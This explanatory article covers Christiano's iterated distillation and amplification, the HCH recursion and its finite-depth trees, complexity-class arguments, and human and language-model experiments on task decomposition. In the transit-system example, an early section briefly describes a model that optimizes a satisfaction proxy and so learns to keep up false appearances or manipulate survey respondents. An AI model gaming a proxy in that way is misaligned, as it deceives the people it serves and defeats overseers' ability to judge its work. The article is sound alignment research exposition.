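# Iterated distillation and amplification: how training is meant to approximate HCH, and whether a trained agent can match a tree of a given depth

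## The training problem and the loop that is meant to solve it

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a scheme for training artificial intelligence on tasks that no human can perform or judge directly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described it in posts and papers in 2017 and 2018, sometimes calling it "iterated amplification". A human answers difficult questions with the help of copies of the current model. Developers then train a new model to give the same answers immediately, without the human. The new model becomes the helper, and the process repeats. If it works, the final model answers roughly as a very large team of humans would, though each person involved did only a small part of the work.

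### Tasks without a training signal

In machine learning, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the model's outputs score well against a standard called the training signal, such as the correct label for a photograph or a reward for winning a game. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) observes that theory usually takes this signal for granted, but in practice it has to come from somewhere.

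*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the training signal comes from. Sometimes an algorithm can supply it, as in Go, where the rules determine who won. Often a person has to supply it, by labelling images or judging whether a car drove well. Other tasks are "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A single person can neither perform these tasks nor understand them well enough to judge how well they were done.

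Their main example is the design of a transit system. Suppose a city has two designs and wants a model that picks the better one. Developers could train the model to copy the verdicts of human planners, but those verdicts may be far from the best possible. They could instead train it on the long-run results of transit systems, but each new data point would take ten years to collect. A third option is to train it on a proxy, something easy to measure that usually goes along with what the city wants, such as user-reported satisfaction. A model that optimizes heavily for reported satisfaction may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate the people who fill in the survey.

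People can split the question into smaller ones. Which design is better depends on how useful each would be, what each would cost and what might go wrong. Cost divides into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and estimating maintenance involves steps such as finding comparable projects and looking up what they spent. Combining the answers takes facts and also value judgments, such as how much a cost today should count against a cost in thirty years. Christiano and colleagues hope that the model will learn both.

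IDA therefore rests on two assumptions, which OpenAI states. A human can break any piece of the task into smaller pieces, and a human can do the very small pieces directly. In the network-security case, nobody can watch over every server and router, but a person can divide the job into examining attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact. A person can also judge whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious.

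### Staying close to human behaviour, or exceeding it

Two familiar training methods are relevant to this problem. In imitation learning, developers record what an expert does and train the model to do the same. In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions, receives a reward based on how well they worked, and learns to favour those that earned more.

Broad and narrow training methods differ partly in how far they let the model stray from what people already do. Broad reinforcement learning occasionally rewards the model for the eventual consequences of its actions and leaves it free to find strategies that nobody thought of. However, it favours strategies that score well on the reward as written, and the best solution to a reward that is almost right can be disastrous. Narrow methods keep the model close to human behaviour. Imitation is the narrowest. In a less narrow method, a person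 scores each small choice by how reasonable it looks, instead of waiting for results. These methods make the model more likely to stay aligned, meaning that it pursues what its user actually wants, but they do not guarantee it. They also tend to keep the model's ability near that of the human it learns from.

Go illustrates that limit clearly. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, compared two networks of the same design, one trained to predict human experts' moves and the other trained on games against itself. The first network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the second defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. Departing from human play did no harm because the rules of Go specify exactly what the designers wanted, whereas nobody has such a rule for "be a good personal assistant".

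IDA is meant to produce a system that is both aligned and much more capable than the best humans, on the assumption that the only systems anyone knows how to align are narrow copies of people. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) describes IDA's target tasks as those that humans cannot solve directly and for which they cannot construct a suitable reward function. Christiano proposes keeping each training step narrow and getting the extra ability from many copies of the model working under a human's direction.

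### One round of the loop

Call the human H and the current model A. The whole scheme then fits in three lines:

```
A ← a model with random weights
repeat:
    A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))
```

In Amplify(H, A), H answers a question with the help of several calls to A. Distill trains a new, faster model to reproduce the amplified system's answers. A round is one amplification followed by one distillation. In the first round, A has random weights and returns gibberish, so H in effect works alone, as Christiano and colleagues note. The resulting model, A_0, imitates H, and A_n is the model after n further rounds.

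The usual illustration is a personal assistant. A_0 has learned to understand instructions in English, write emails and schedule meetings as H would. (The example assumes much better imitation learning than anyone had when the scheme appeared.) A_0 has no ability that H lacks, but it runs far faster than H, and H can use many copies at once.

Amplification exploits those two advantages. Suppose a client wants the coming month organised. H asks one copy of A_0 when to schedule the recurring team meetings, asks another what to order for the client's lunches, and has a third balance the client's budget. Each copy quickly gives roughly the answer H would have reached with much more time. H reads the answers, perhaps notices that the budget does not cover the lunches, asks again, and settles on a plan. The plan is better than one H would have made alone, but every such request takes up H's attention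 and requires several calls to the model.

Distillation trains a single agent, A_1, to do quickly what took H and several copies of A_0 working together. Amplify(H, A_0) replaces H as the teacher, and developers train A_1 to go straight from the client's request to the team's decision. In the next round, H works with copies of A_1. Each copy can handle "organise the month" as a single task, so H can attempt something larger, and developers use the result to train A_2. H can delegate larger tasks each round, even though H's own ability doesn't improve.

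The 2018 paper applies the loop to question answering and specifies each step. H receives a question Q and asks a fixed number k of subquestions, one at a time. The current model answers each one before H asks the next, and H then gives a final answer to Q. The new model trains on pairs of a question and its final answer, without the subquestions and subanswers. Christiano and colleagues point out that the copies don't have to work together efficiently, because the new model can still learn from the amplified system even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one.

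### AlphaGo Zero as the standard analogy

The second Go network above belonged to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the game from its rules alone. DeepMind announced it on 18 October 2017. A day later, Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) presented it as a proof of concept for his scheme.

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, which takes a board position and returns a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of how likely the current player is to win. In training, the program uses these probabilities as a first guess and runs a tree search before each move to explore how the game might continue. Each simulated line of play favours moves that the network rates highly, moves that have gone well so far in the search and moves that the search has seldom tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and that value updates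 the running average for every move that led there. Silver and colleagues used 1,600 simulations per move in their main three-day run, which took about 0.4 seconds. The search then returns its own move probabilities, π, which weight each move by how often the simulations chose it. These usually favour much stronger moves than p does.

The program plays whole games against itself in this way and records who won, z, as +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the quantity

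l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the network's forecast towards the true winner, the middle term pulls its first guess towards the result of the search, and the last only keeps the weights from growing too large. Putting the updated network back into the search makes the search stronger, which gives the network a better target to learn from. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes each iteration as improving the system by a small amount. After 4.9 million games, the program won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

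This corresponds closely to IDA. The first guess p corresponds to A, the search to Amplify, and training p towards π to distillation. In both cases, the weaker component "chases this moving target", as Christiano puts it, and the process settles only when the slower procedure no longer improves on the quick one. The general method is called expert iteration. A network learns to imitate a search that uses the network itself and is scored by an outside objective.

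IDA differs mainly in having no outside objective. Nothing in it corresponds to z, the winner determined by the rules of Go at the end of every game. In IDA, a good answer is by definition the sort that H would assemble from the subanswers. Christiano and colleagues describe the objective as implicit in the way H coordinates the copies. According to OpenAI, expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while iterated amplification builds one from scratch.

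Commenters on Christiano's post discussed how much this weakens the analogy. One argued that tree search works as amplification because somebody eventually wins, which keeps p from drifting away from reality, and a reply agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable. Another asked whether IDA has an anchor too, since the chain of consultation ends with H answering without help. IDA does have this anchor, but it is weaker. A simulated game of Go produces a true result even if both sides play at random, but if H consistently misjudges some kind of question, distillation copies the mistake and there is no final score to reveal it. The analogy also covers only ability, not safety. Both steps of IDA have to preserve alignment, and Christiano says that tree search in pursuit of a simple real-world goal would not.

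### What "at once" means for a neural network

Distillation replaces a slow procedure with a model that answers at once, and how much the model can do at once depends on how neural networks compute. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and passes on the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) works through an example with one input, two inner layers of four units each and one output, and counts nine elementary operations along the longest path.

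A forward pass is one run from input to output, through every layer in order. The designers choose the number of layers, and a harder question does not add any. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the transformer, the design behind current language models, a longer input makes the computation wider but no deeper.

A language model produces one token, a word or part of a word, in each forward pass. Chain of thought is the text of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. Each token becomes input to the next pass, so the first layers can then use what the last layers computed, and a model that writes T tokens gets T passes in sequence instead of one.

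### The two claims

Each round of IDA is supposed to add a level of consultation. A_0 imitates H, A_1 imitates H with copies of A_0 as helpers, and A_2 imitates H with copies of A_1 as helpers, so A_n should answer as H would at the top of a tree of consultations n levels deep. Christiano calls the unlimited version of this tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The 2018 paper makes a more guarded claim, that "if all goes well" the trained agent approximates the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of H.

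The second claim is that the match concerns only answers and holds whatever the trained model looks like inside. Christiano and colleagues describe the decomposition into subquestions as an artifact of training that the process discards, and expect the agent generally not to follow it. The agent may learn shortcuts for solving a problem as a whole. On this view, a model could give the answers that a tree of several hundred people would give, even if no part of the model corresponds to any one person.

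## HCH and its finite-depth versions

HCH is a definition of an ideal question-answerer that nobody could run as a program. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), which first appeared on 29 January 2016, Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer any question if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

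Christiano wanted a precise way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", roughly what a person would conclude after thinking a question through as well as possible. He wrote that HCH had plenty of problems but that he knew of nothing better.

The definition also fits in one line. Write H(Q, M) for the answer that H gives to question Q when H can consult a machine M. Then M is an HCH if

M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q.

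M stands on both sides of the equation, and most of the difficulties with HCH come from that.

In a comment on Christiano's post, Rafael Harth adds two details missing from the story about Hugh. HCH is a family of schemes that differ in who the person is and how long each copy may think, say an hour. Time also has to stop for each person while the copies below work, so that every answer seems to arrive at once.

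### Cutting the tree off at depth n

The finite versions build the tree from the bottom up:

HCH_0(Q) = H(Q, no machine)

HCH_n(Q) = H(Q, HCH_(n−1))

HCH_0 is H working alone. HCH_1 is H with helpers who each work alone, and HCH_2 is H with helpers who each have their own helpers working alone. In the notation of the training loop, HCH_n is Amplify(H, HCH_(n−1)), except that the helpers are perfect copies instead of trained models.

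If each person may ask b subquestions, there is one person at the top, b people on the next level, b² on the level below, and bⁿ at the bottom. The whole tree contains

1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ

people, which equals (b^(n+1) − 1)/(b − 1) when b is greater than 1. With b = 1 the tree is a single chain of n + 1 people.

| Depth n | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| 3 | 15 | 40 | 1,111 |
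| 5 | 63 | 364 | 111,111 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 88,573 | 11,111,111,111 |

These figures are upper limits, because a person who can answer a question unaided won't consult anyone. They also count every consultation, and many may be duplicates.

One commenter on the post, cousin_it, asked about a tree with ten levels in which each person thinks for a day and asks ten questions. This tree has a depth of nine, contains about 1.1 billion people, and uses about three million years of human work. About nine in ten of the people are at the bottom level and have nobody to ask.

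### How the recursion ends

Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, doubted that the infinite version could work. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect imitation of Hugh must do the same, and so must the next one. If the real Hugh doesn't ask, the machine is never used. Kennaway asked how the last copy could differ from the ones above it.

The copies of Hugh don't have to differ from one another, because each receives a different question. A commenter called Vaniver replied that Hugh can follow a single rule throughout: answer the question if he can, and otherwise split it and ask about the parts. In Vaniver's example, the top copy of Hugh cannot prove a mathematical conjecture, but he thinks he could if he had three smaller results, lemmas A, B and C, so he asks the machine for each separately. The copy who receives A is stuck too, but could prove it with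 lemmas Aa, Ab and Ac. The copy who receives Aa sees how to prove it and sends back the proof without asking anyone.

The copy working on A has a proof, a disproof or a "don't know" for each of his three lemmas. He either writes up a conclusion about A or asks about some new part of the problem. Answers pass up the tree until the top copy can say something about the conjecture. If every lemma splits into three and the copies on the third level can all finish unaided, the job takes 13 people and HCH_2 is deep enough. Vaniver points out that copies in different branches may together prove the same lemma thousands of times, since the branches don't share results.

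Some strategies never finish. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, the result is "an infinite tower that never does any work". Questions can also be circular, with A depending on B, B on C, and C on A. Vaniver suggests that Hugh attach to each question a count of how many times he has subdivided it, or the whole list of questions that led to it. A copy who finds his own question in that list can then report that he could not make progress.

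Kennaway proposed a stricter rule, under which Hugh may ask the machine only questions that are "smaller" than his own under some well-ordering. A well-ordering has no endless descending sequence, so every chain of questions must end. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, uses such an ordering in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). His H simulates a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. Each question describes the computer's current state and its tape. H carries out one step, then reports the result if the computation has ended or asks about the new state if it hasn't. Each question is one step nearer the end than the one before, so the consultation stops if the program does. A program that runs for a thousand steps needs a chain of about a thousand people.

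Kennaway still thought Hugh gained little, since he would only get the answer he would have reached unaided, but faster. That may be true if Hugh has unlimited time and paper. But each copy in the tree has only an hour, and the case for depth is that a tree of such people can do things that one of them cannot.

### Several machines can satisfy the definition

Suppose that when someone asks Hugh whether a bridge is safe, he puts the same question to the machine and repeats its answer. A machine that returns "yes" imitates him perfectly, because he then answers "yes" too, and the same is true of a machine that returns "no". So the definition doesn't settle the answer, even though Hugh's strategy is completely specified. Each solution of M(Q) = H(Q, M) is a fixed point, because feeding M into the right-hand side gives M back. If Hugh instead reports the opposite of whatever he hears, the only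 machine that fits is one that answers at random, "yes" half the time.

The bridge is a trivial case, but cousin_it raised a more worrying one, a possible "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same text as his own answer. If Hugh consults the machine on every question, a machine that always returns this text satisfies the definition. Each copy of Hugh reads the text and repeats it, so nobody in the infinite tree has to compose it. A milder example from the same comment is a machine irrationally convinced that God exists and that no one can communicate the proof. Developers would presumably approximate HCH without simulating a great many people, so cousin_it asked whether the approximation would reach the right fixed point.

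Christiano accepted the point. If the questions aren't well-founded, meaning that some chain of them can go on forever, then even a complete specification of H leaves a whole class of solutions. He thought that if one of those is bad, somebody has to rule it out, and he "wouldn't count on a method magically finding the answer".

The trouble does not arise when every chain of questions ends, provided H always responds in the same way to the same information. Any two machines that satisfy the definition must then give the same answers. If two of them disagreed about some question Q, H must have received different answers to some subquestion. Before the first such difference, H had seen the same things in both cases, so H asked both machines the same subquestion, and they disagreed about it. The same reasoning applies to that subquestion, then to one of its own subquestions, and so on forever,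 which is impossible if every chain ends.

This argument works for one question at a time. Hugh's conjecture has a single answer under HCH even if he keeps returning to the same questions about bridges. The universal answer cannot take over there either, because the copy who proves Aa never reads anything from the machine.

Finite trees avoid the problem whatever strategy Hugh uses. HCH_0 depends on H alone, HCH_1 on H and HCH_0, and so on, so each level has exactly one definition and none refers to itself. In the bridge example, HCH_0 gives Hugh's unaided opinion and every deeper tree repeats it. If Hugh instead always reports the opposite of what he hears, the answer flips with each added level. Each HCH_n is still well defined, but the sequence never settles, so HCH isn't always what HCH_n becomes as n grows. If a question's consultation ends within some fixed number of levels, HCH_n and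 HCH agree from that depth on, provided that H answers the same way without a machine as with an unused one.

Cutting the tree off at a finite depth removes only the answers that, in the infinite tree, each copy of H gives because the copies below it gave them. A finite tree can still return a bad answer, including a universal one, but some copy of H would first have to write it without having read it anywhere. It could then spread up the tree.

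### Weak and strong HCH

The trees described so far are weak HCH, in which a person sends a helper one question, gets back an answer, and has no other contact with that helper. In strong HCH, a person can hold a dialogue with a helper and return to the same helper later. Messages can also contain pointers, which are references to other helpers or to stored data that the recipient can look up.

Pointers matter because H can read only so much in an hour. In Hubinger's model of weak HCH, questions and answers are finite pieces of text that H can read and write in a reasonable time. In strong HCH, a message can also point to any quantity of text, which may contain further pointers. In the Turing machine example, a weak tree has to copy the entire tape into every question, so the method fails once the tape is too long to copy. A strong tree can store the tape as a chain of notes, each pointing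 to its neighbours. H reads one symbol, changes it and passes on the pointers, so the length of the tape no longer matters. According to Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), an unlimited strong tree can provably solve a much larger class of problems than an unlimited weak one.

Writers have used the name "HCH" for both the weak and strong versions. The 2016 definition describes the weak version and links to a separate post on strong HCH. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, warns that most people take "HCH" to mean weak HCH, while Christiano had come to mean the strong kind. In the comments on the original post, he already assumed that the people could use pointers when he answered the question about ten levels. A claim about how much "HCH" can do may therefore depend on a feature that the original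 definition lacks. The formula for the number of people in the tree belongs to the weak version, since it is a poor measure of the amount of work once people can return to the same helper many times.

### Versions that someone could train

No one can produce a perfect imitation of Hugh, so Christiano also defines versions that use an actual learning algorithm. For a predictor P, HCH^P is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCH^P. For a reinforcement learner, max-HCH is the output the learner chooses when it tries to get the best evaluation from a human who has consulted max-HCH. In a third version, participants in a market bet on what the human will say.

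Christiano calls HCH^P and P's prediction of HCH "totally different", though they are easy to confuse. Suppose P often gets currency conversions wrong. In HCH^P, a person planning a foreign purchase asks P for the conversion, receives a wrong figure and builds a budget on it. P then predicts that faulty budget. To predict HCH, P must instead predict the budget the person would write if every helper were a perfect copy of a human with perfect helpers. This prediction may be wrong, but P's conversion errors are not part of what it is predicting.

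Christiano expects HCH^P to make worse predictions in general, but it is easier to implement because developers can collect its training data with IDA's loop, whereas they have no record of what HCH would say. Arbital's version of the post, *Humans consulting HCH*, draws the same contrast for reinforcement learning, comparing max-HCH with a learner that maximizes the score HCH itself would give. The learner judged by HCH seems much more likely to act well, but conventional techniques cannot train it because nobody can supply HCH's scores.

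IDA with imitation learning moves towards HCH^P. If further training stops changing the model, its output is its own prediction of what H would say when consulting it. Harth's comment describes the finite stages, in which HCH^P_0 is P's learned prediction of the human's output and each later stage takes another training run. Harth has each stage predict the output of the previous stage, but to fit Christiano's definition it has to predict the output of a human who consults the previous stage. HCH^P would be the limit of these stages, and reaching it would take infinitely many training runs.

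Neither HCH^P nor max-HCH can be more capable than the learner inside it, because every answer from HCH^P is an output of P and every answer from max-HCH is an output of the reinforcement learner. If P cannot compute the answer to a question, HCH^P will get it wrong even if the ideal HCH would get it right.

It is less clear whether the two versions can at least equal their learners. Christiano wrote that he didn't know, but his intuition was that max-HCH probably could and HCH^P probably couldn't. Arbital's wording is softer and calls the prospects of HCH^P "much dicier". The post gives no reason, but a plausible one is that P has to predict what a person would actually write. A predictor that could translate better than any human gets no credit for a better translation than the human, even with help, would have written. A reinforcement learner can score well with the better translation,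 as long as the human recognises it as better.

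## What extra depth is supposed to buy

A model that matches HCH_10 is more useful than one that matches HCH_3 only if the deeper tree can answer questions that the shallower one cannot. Extra levels don't always help. When Hugh just repeated the machine's opinion about the bridge, a tree of any depth gave his unaided answer. We can work out exactly what each level adds for some logical puzzles, but for the questions IDA is meant for, such as choosing a transit system, we have only guesses and a few experiments.

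### A formula that needs one level per variable

Suppose H receives a formula whose variables can each be true or false, with a phrase in front that governs each variable. "There exists" means that the rest must hold for at least one of the two values, and "for all" means that it must hold for both. Here is an example with three variables:

there exists x such that for all y there exists z such that (x or y) and (y differs from z)

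H removes "there exists x" from the formula and asks two subquestions, one with x replaced by "true" and one with x replaced by "false". H answers "true" if at least one helper does. The helpers split on y in the same way, but because y comes with "for all", each helper answers "true" only if both of their own helpers do. By the third level no variables remain, and each person there only has to check a statement such as "(true or false) and (false differs from true)".

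| x | y | Answer for z = false | Answer for z = true | Does some z work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | yes |
| true | false | false | true | yes |
| false | true | true | false | yes |
| false | false | false | false | no |

The helper who received x = true sees two yeses and answers "true", while the helper who received x = false sees a yes and a no and answers "false". H needs only one "true" answer, so the formula is true. This took 15 people, eight of them at the bottom. A formula with n variables needs a tree of depth n, with 2ⁿ people at the bottom.

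If the tree is one level too shallow, each person at the bottom gets a formula with one variable left and has to try both values alone. Every further missing level doubles the number of cases each of them must check. If a person can check 16 cases in an hour, a tree of depth n can handle n + 4 variables, so each added level lets the tree handle one more. A formula with 30 variables has over a billion cases. One person checking a case every second would need 34 years, but in a tree of depth 30 nobody has to do more than read a formula and combine two answers.

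### PSPACE and larger classes

These formulas matter because a fast program can turn any problem in the class PSPACE into one of them, with polynomially many variables. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, where "polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Examples include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and counting the primes below a very large number.

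Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) used this fact in *AI safety via debate* to study a related scheme in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. One debater chooses the values for "there exists", the other those for "for all", and the judge checks the single case that results. Even if the judge can take only a polynomial number of steps, debates of polynomial length can settle any question in PSPACE, provided both sides play perfectly. Irving and colleagues observe that amplification matches another definition of PSPACE, recursion of polynomial depth. The tree may contain exponentially many people, but a computer that works through it one branch at a time needs to store only its current path.

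For amplification, this result requires trees that get deeper as the questions get longer. If H works in polynomial time and the depth stays fixed at five, an ordinary program could do the whole tree's work in polynomial time. Such a tree may do far more work than one person, but it can't solve a new class of problems. In debate, by contrast, each statement can extend what the judge is able to settle. A judge alone can settle problems in P, the class solvable in polynomial time. One statement from a debater extends this to NP, where the judge only has to check an answer, and each further statement adds a level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that most theorists believe keeps growing.

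The depth a question needs also depends on how H splits it. Simulating a thousand steps of a computer took a chain of about a thousand people when each carried out a single step. H could instead ask one helper for the computer's state after half the steps, then give that state to a second helper to simulate the rest. If everyone below does the same, ten levels are enough, though the tree contains about two thousand people. Choosing the best of a thousand holiday destinations also takes about ten levels if H can compare only two at a time. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate would need only two statements, because one side names a destination and the other names a better one if it can.

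*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, by Evan Hubinger, extends this kind of comparison to other training schemes. He says a scheme "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, H has a polynomial-time strategy under which a perfectly trained model always gives the right answer. He assumes that training can produce a model of any strength, and he proves only lower bounds on what each scheme can do. He first proved that weak HCH accesses PSPACE, and later raised this to EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, which contains PSPACE and is probably larger.

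The improvement comes from asking about one tape position at a time instead of writing out the computer's whole tape. H asks which symbol was at position j after step i, and the helper works this out from a few answers about step i − 1. The question stays short because it contains little more than two numbers, and even a trillion takes only thirteen digits to write. However, each level goes back just one step, so a computation of a trillion steps needs about a trillion levels. This result may therefore need exponential depth, compared with polynomial depth for the PSPACE result.

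Strong HCH, where pointers remove the limit on the tape's length, reaches a still larger class called R, which contains every yes-or-no problem that can be solved by a program that always finishes. In Hubinger's strategy, the tree's depth again depends on the program's running time, and no single computable limit covers the programs for every problem in R.

Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE. A commenter on Hubinger's post went further, arguing that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P, and a perfectly trained model would have to, then nobody can build such a model, and safety arguments about perfect models don't cover the ones people do build. Another commenter thought this took complexity classes too literally, because the classes describe how difficulty grows with problem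 size, whereas people have fixed limits. A person can solve any small instance of a logic puzzle that is hard in general, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that counts as easy. The formal arguments therefore show that depth can matter a great deal, but not how much ten levels would add if each person had a day, and whether a trained network could reproduce the result is a separate question.

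### Ten levels and one day per person

For everyday problems, the argument for depth is that many people with little time can do the work of one person with a lot of time. For example, someone deciding where to buy a house has hundreds of cities to consider, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood has dozens of relevant features. One copy of the buyer could look into safety in one neighbourhood while another looks into prices there. A third could combine their reports into an overall judgment, and others could compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one is left. This works because the parts are nearly independent and nobody has to learn anything difficult.

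Christiano made a much bolder estimate for cousin_it's ten-level tree, in which 1.1 billion people each have a day. He put its ability at roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if people could use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it replied that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like for someone at each level. Christiano did not answer in that thread.

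The tree's main difficulty is learning rather than the amount of labour. It has far more working time than the little over two centuries it took to get from calculus to general relativity, but the people who made that progress spent years learning the subject first. In the tree, anything that takes more than a day to learn has to be divided among several people, none of whom knows all of it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this difficulty more precise in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. His workers are clever but start with only arithmetic, and each can come to understand algebra by the end of its single day. He asks how a system of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that uses second derivatives, which describe how a slope changes, without writing out the full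 table of them, called the Hessian. A beginner can picture a second derivative as acceleration. Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization, which he admits was already out of date, because he knows of no similar picture that would let someone use it in a design without understanding calculus.

No worker has time to understand the method, so the workers would have to follow rules that together amount to an intelligence none of them understands. Yudkowsky compares such a worker to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. The formal results do not resolve his objection, because Hubinger's workers also operate a Turing machine. A tree of people can run any suitable program it is given, but the dispute is about whether the workers could come up with one.

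Yudkowsky also questions whether thinking for longer keeps improving the results. He imagines a network that picks better Go moves the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Developers could train a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, and then repeat the process. They would get a faster player that stops improving at the same level, because the network gets no outside information about which moves win. Christiano agrees that amplification can do no better than letting the human think for as long as they like. He doesn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each person has only a short time.

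Christiano responds to the example of workers who know only algebra by proposing to "actually run the experiment". Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time, so he wanted Yudkowsky to name simpler tasks on which Yudkowsky expected the approach to fail. Christiano thought models might manage some tasks that looked even harder to him than Hessian-free optimization. He describes the disagreement as being about whether cognitive work can be decomposed, and hoped they could settle it by finding concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed.

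### Experiments with human workers

In a progress update, Ought (2018), a non-profit research organisation, described two web apps for experiments on "factored cognition", the hypothesis that people can split hard thinking into small pieces and give them to workers who each see little of the whole. In the first app, Mosaic, participants asked and answered questions recursively, much as in weak HCH. The second, Relay, did not impose that structure, because Ought wanted to see how people would divide the work themselves. Neither app supported automation, so participants had to do the work by hand.

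Running the experiments also meant deciding which participant should see which piece of work next, and that decision can depend on what the others have found. Ought treated it as another question for the system, such as "Which workspace should we show next to user #312?" It expected this kind of reasoning to be critical to whether factored cognition works.

In one version of the relay, programmers worked on a mathematical problem in ten-minute turns and left notes for the next person. The format suits problems that take a programmer several hours, such as finding the smallest cube for which exactly five rearrangements of the digits are cubes. Teams made progress when someone could isolate a part small enough to finish in one turn. For example, one problem about primes needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, and a participant could write that in ten minutes without understanding the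 rest. Participants spent other turns tidying the notes and planning the next steps. Some problems seemed out of reach for people with only ten minutes each.

A relay is a chain, so it provides little evidence about how much a branching tree gains from another level. It does test whether people can pass on an idea intact without having time to master it, which Yudkowsky doubts. But the participants were already programmers with years of training before their ten minutes began, whereas Yudkowsky's workers have only what they can learn in one day.

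Full trees are harder to organise. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, said on the AI safety podcast AXRP that a tree with 30 positions needs 30 different people. Nobody can fill two positions, because they would bring context from the first that the person in the second isn't supposed to have. Even a tree of depth three with three questions per person therefore needs 40 participants, and depth ten is impractical. Ought's researchers discussed early on how to reach larger sizes by automating the splitting of questions or by storing and reusing answers. Because experiments with people are limited to small trees, a failure with a few dozen participants would be weak evidence against a tree of a billion.

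### Language models that call themselves

Language models make it practical to run trees of several hundred workers. Since late 2025, researchers have built systems in which a model splits up a task at run time and calls itself on the parts. These systems amplify a model without distilling the result into a new one, and researchers can use them to test directly whether a second or third level helps.

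*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores a long input as a variable in a programming environment, so that the model does not have to read it all at once. The model writes code that inspects pieces of the input and sends them to further model calls. At depth 0, it can run code but cannot call other models. At depth 1, it can call ordinary language models, and at greater depths the models it calls can also split up their own tasks. When GPT-5 was the top model, it called the smaller GPT-5-mini, so the models below it were weaker, unlike in HCH.

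One of the four tasks is to search 1,000 documents for an answer, and another is to answer questions about a collection of code. The third, OOLONG, requires labelling almost every entry in a long list and adding up the results. The last, OOLONG-Pairs, requires comparing almost every pair of entries.

| Model and task | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, code questions | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
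| GPT-5, document search | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, code questions | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, document search | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

On OOLONG-Pairs, which has just 20 questions, GPT-5 kept improving through all three levels, while its average cost per question rose only from 33 cents at depth 1 to 39 cents at depth 3. On OOLONG, nearly all of GPT-5's gain came with the first level, and the later rise from 56 to 58 is one question out of 50. Qwen3-Coder improved sharply at the second level of document search but got steadily worse at code questions as depth increased. Zhang and colleagues attribute its generally poorer results at greater depth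 to its frequent syntax errors, which spread when the models it calls make them too.

Scores depended on more than the number of levels. With GPT-5, an agent that could also call other models, but received the whole input directly instead of as a stored variable, scored 28.4 on OOLONG-Pairs, against 58.0 for the depth-1 system. Hints about how to split the problems also helped. On a separate set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% at depth 1 and 65.6% at depth 1 with the hints. Without the hints, its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26% to 5.6%.

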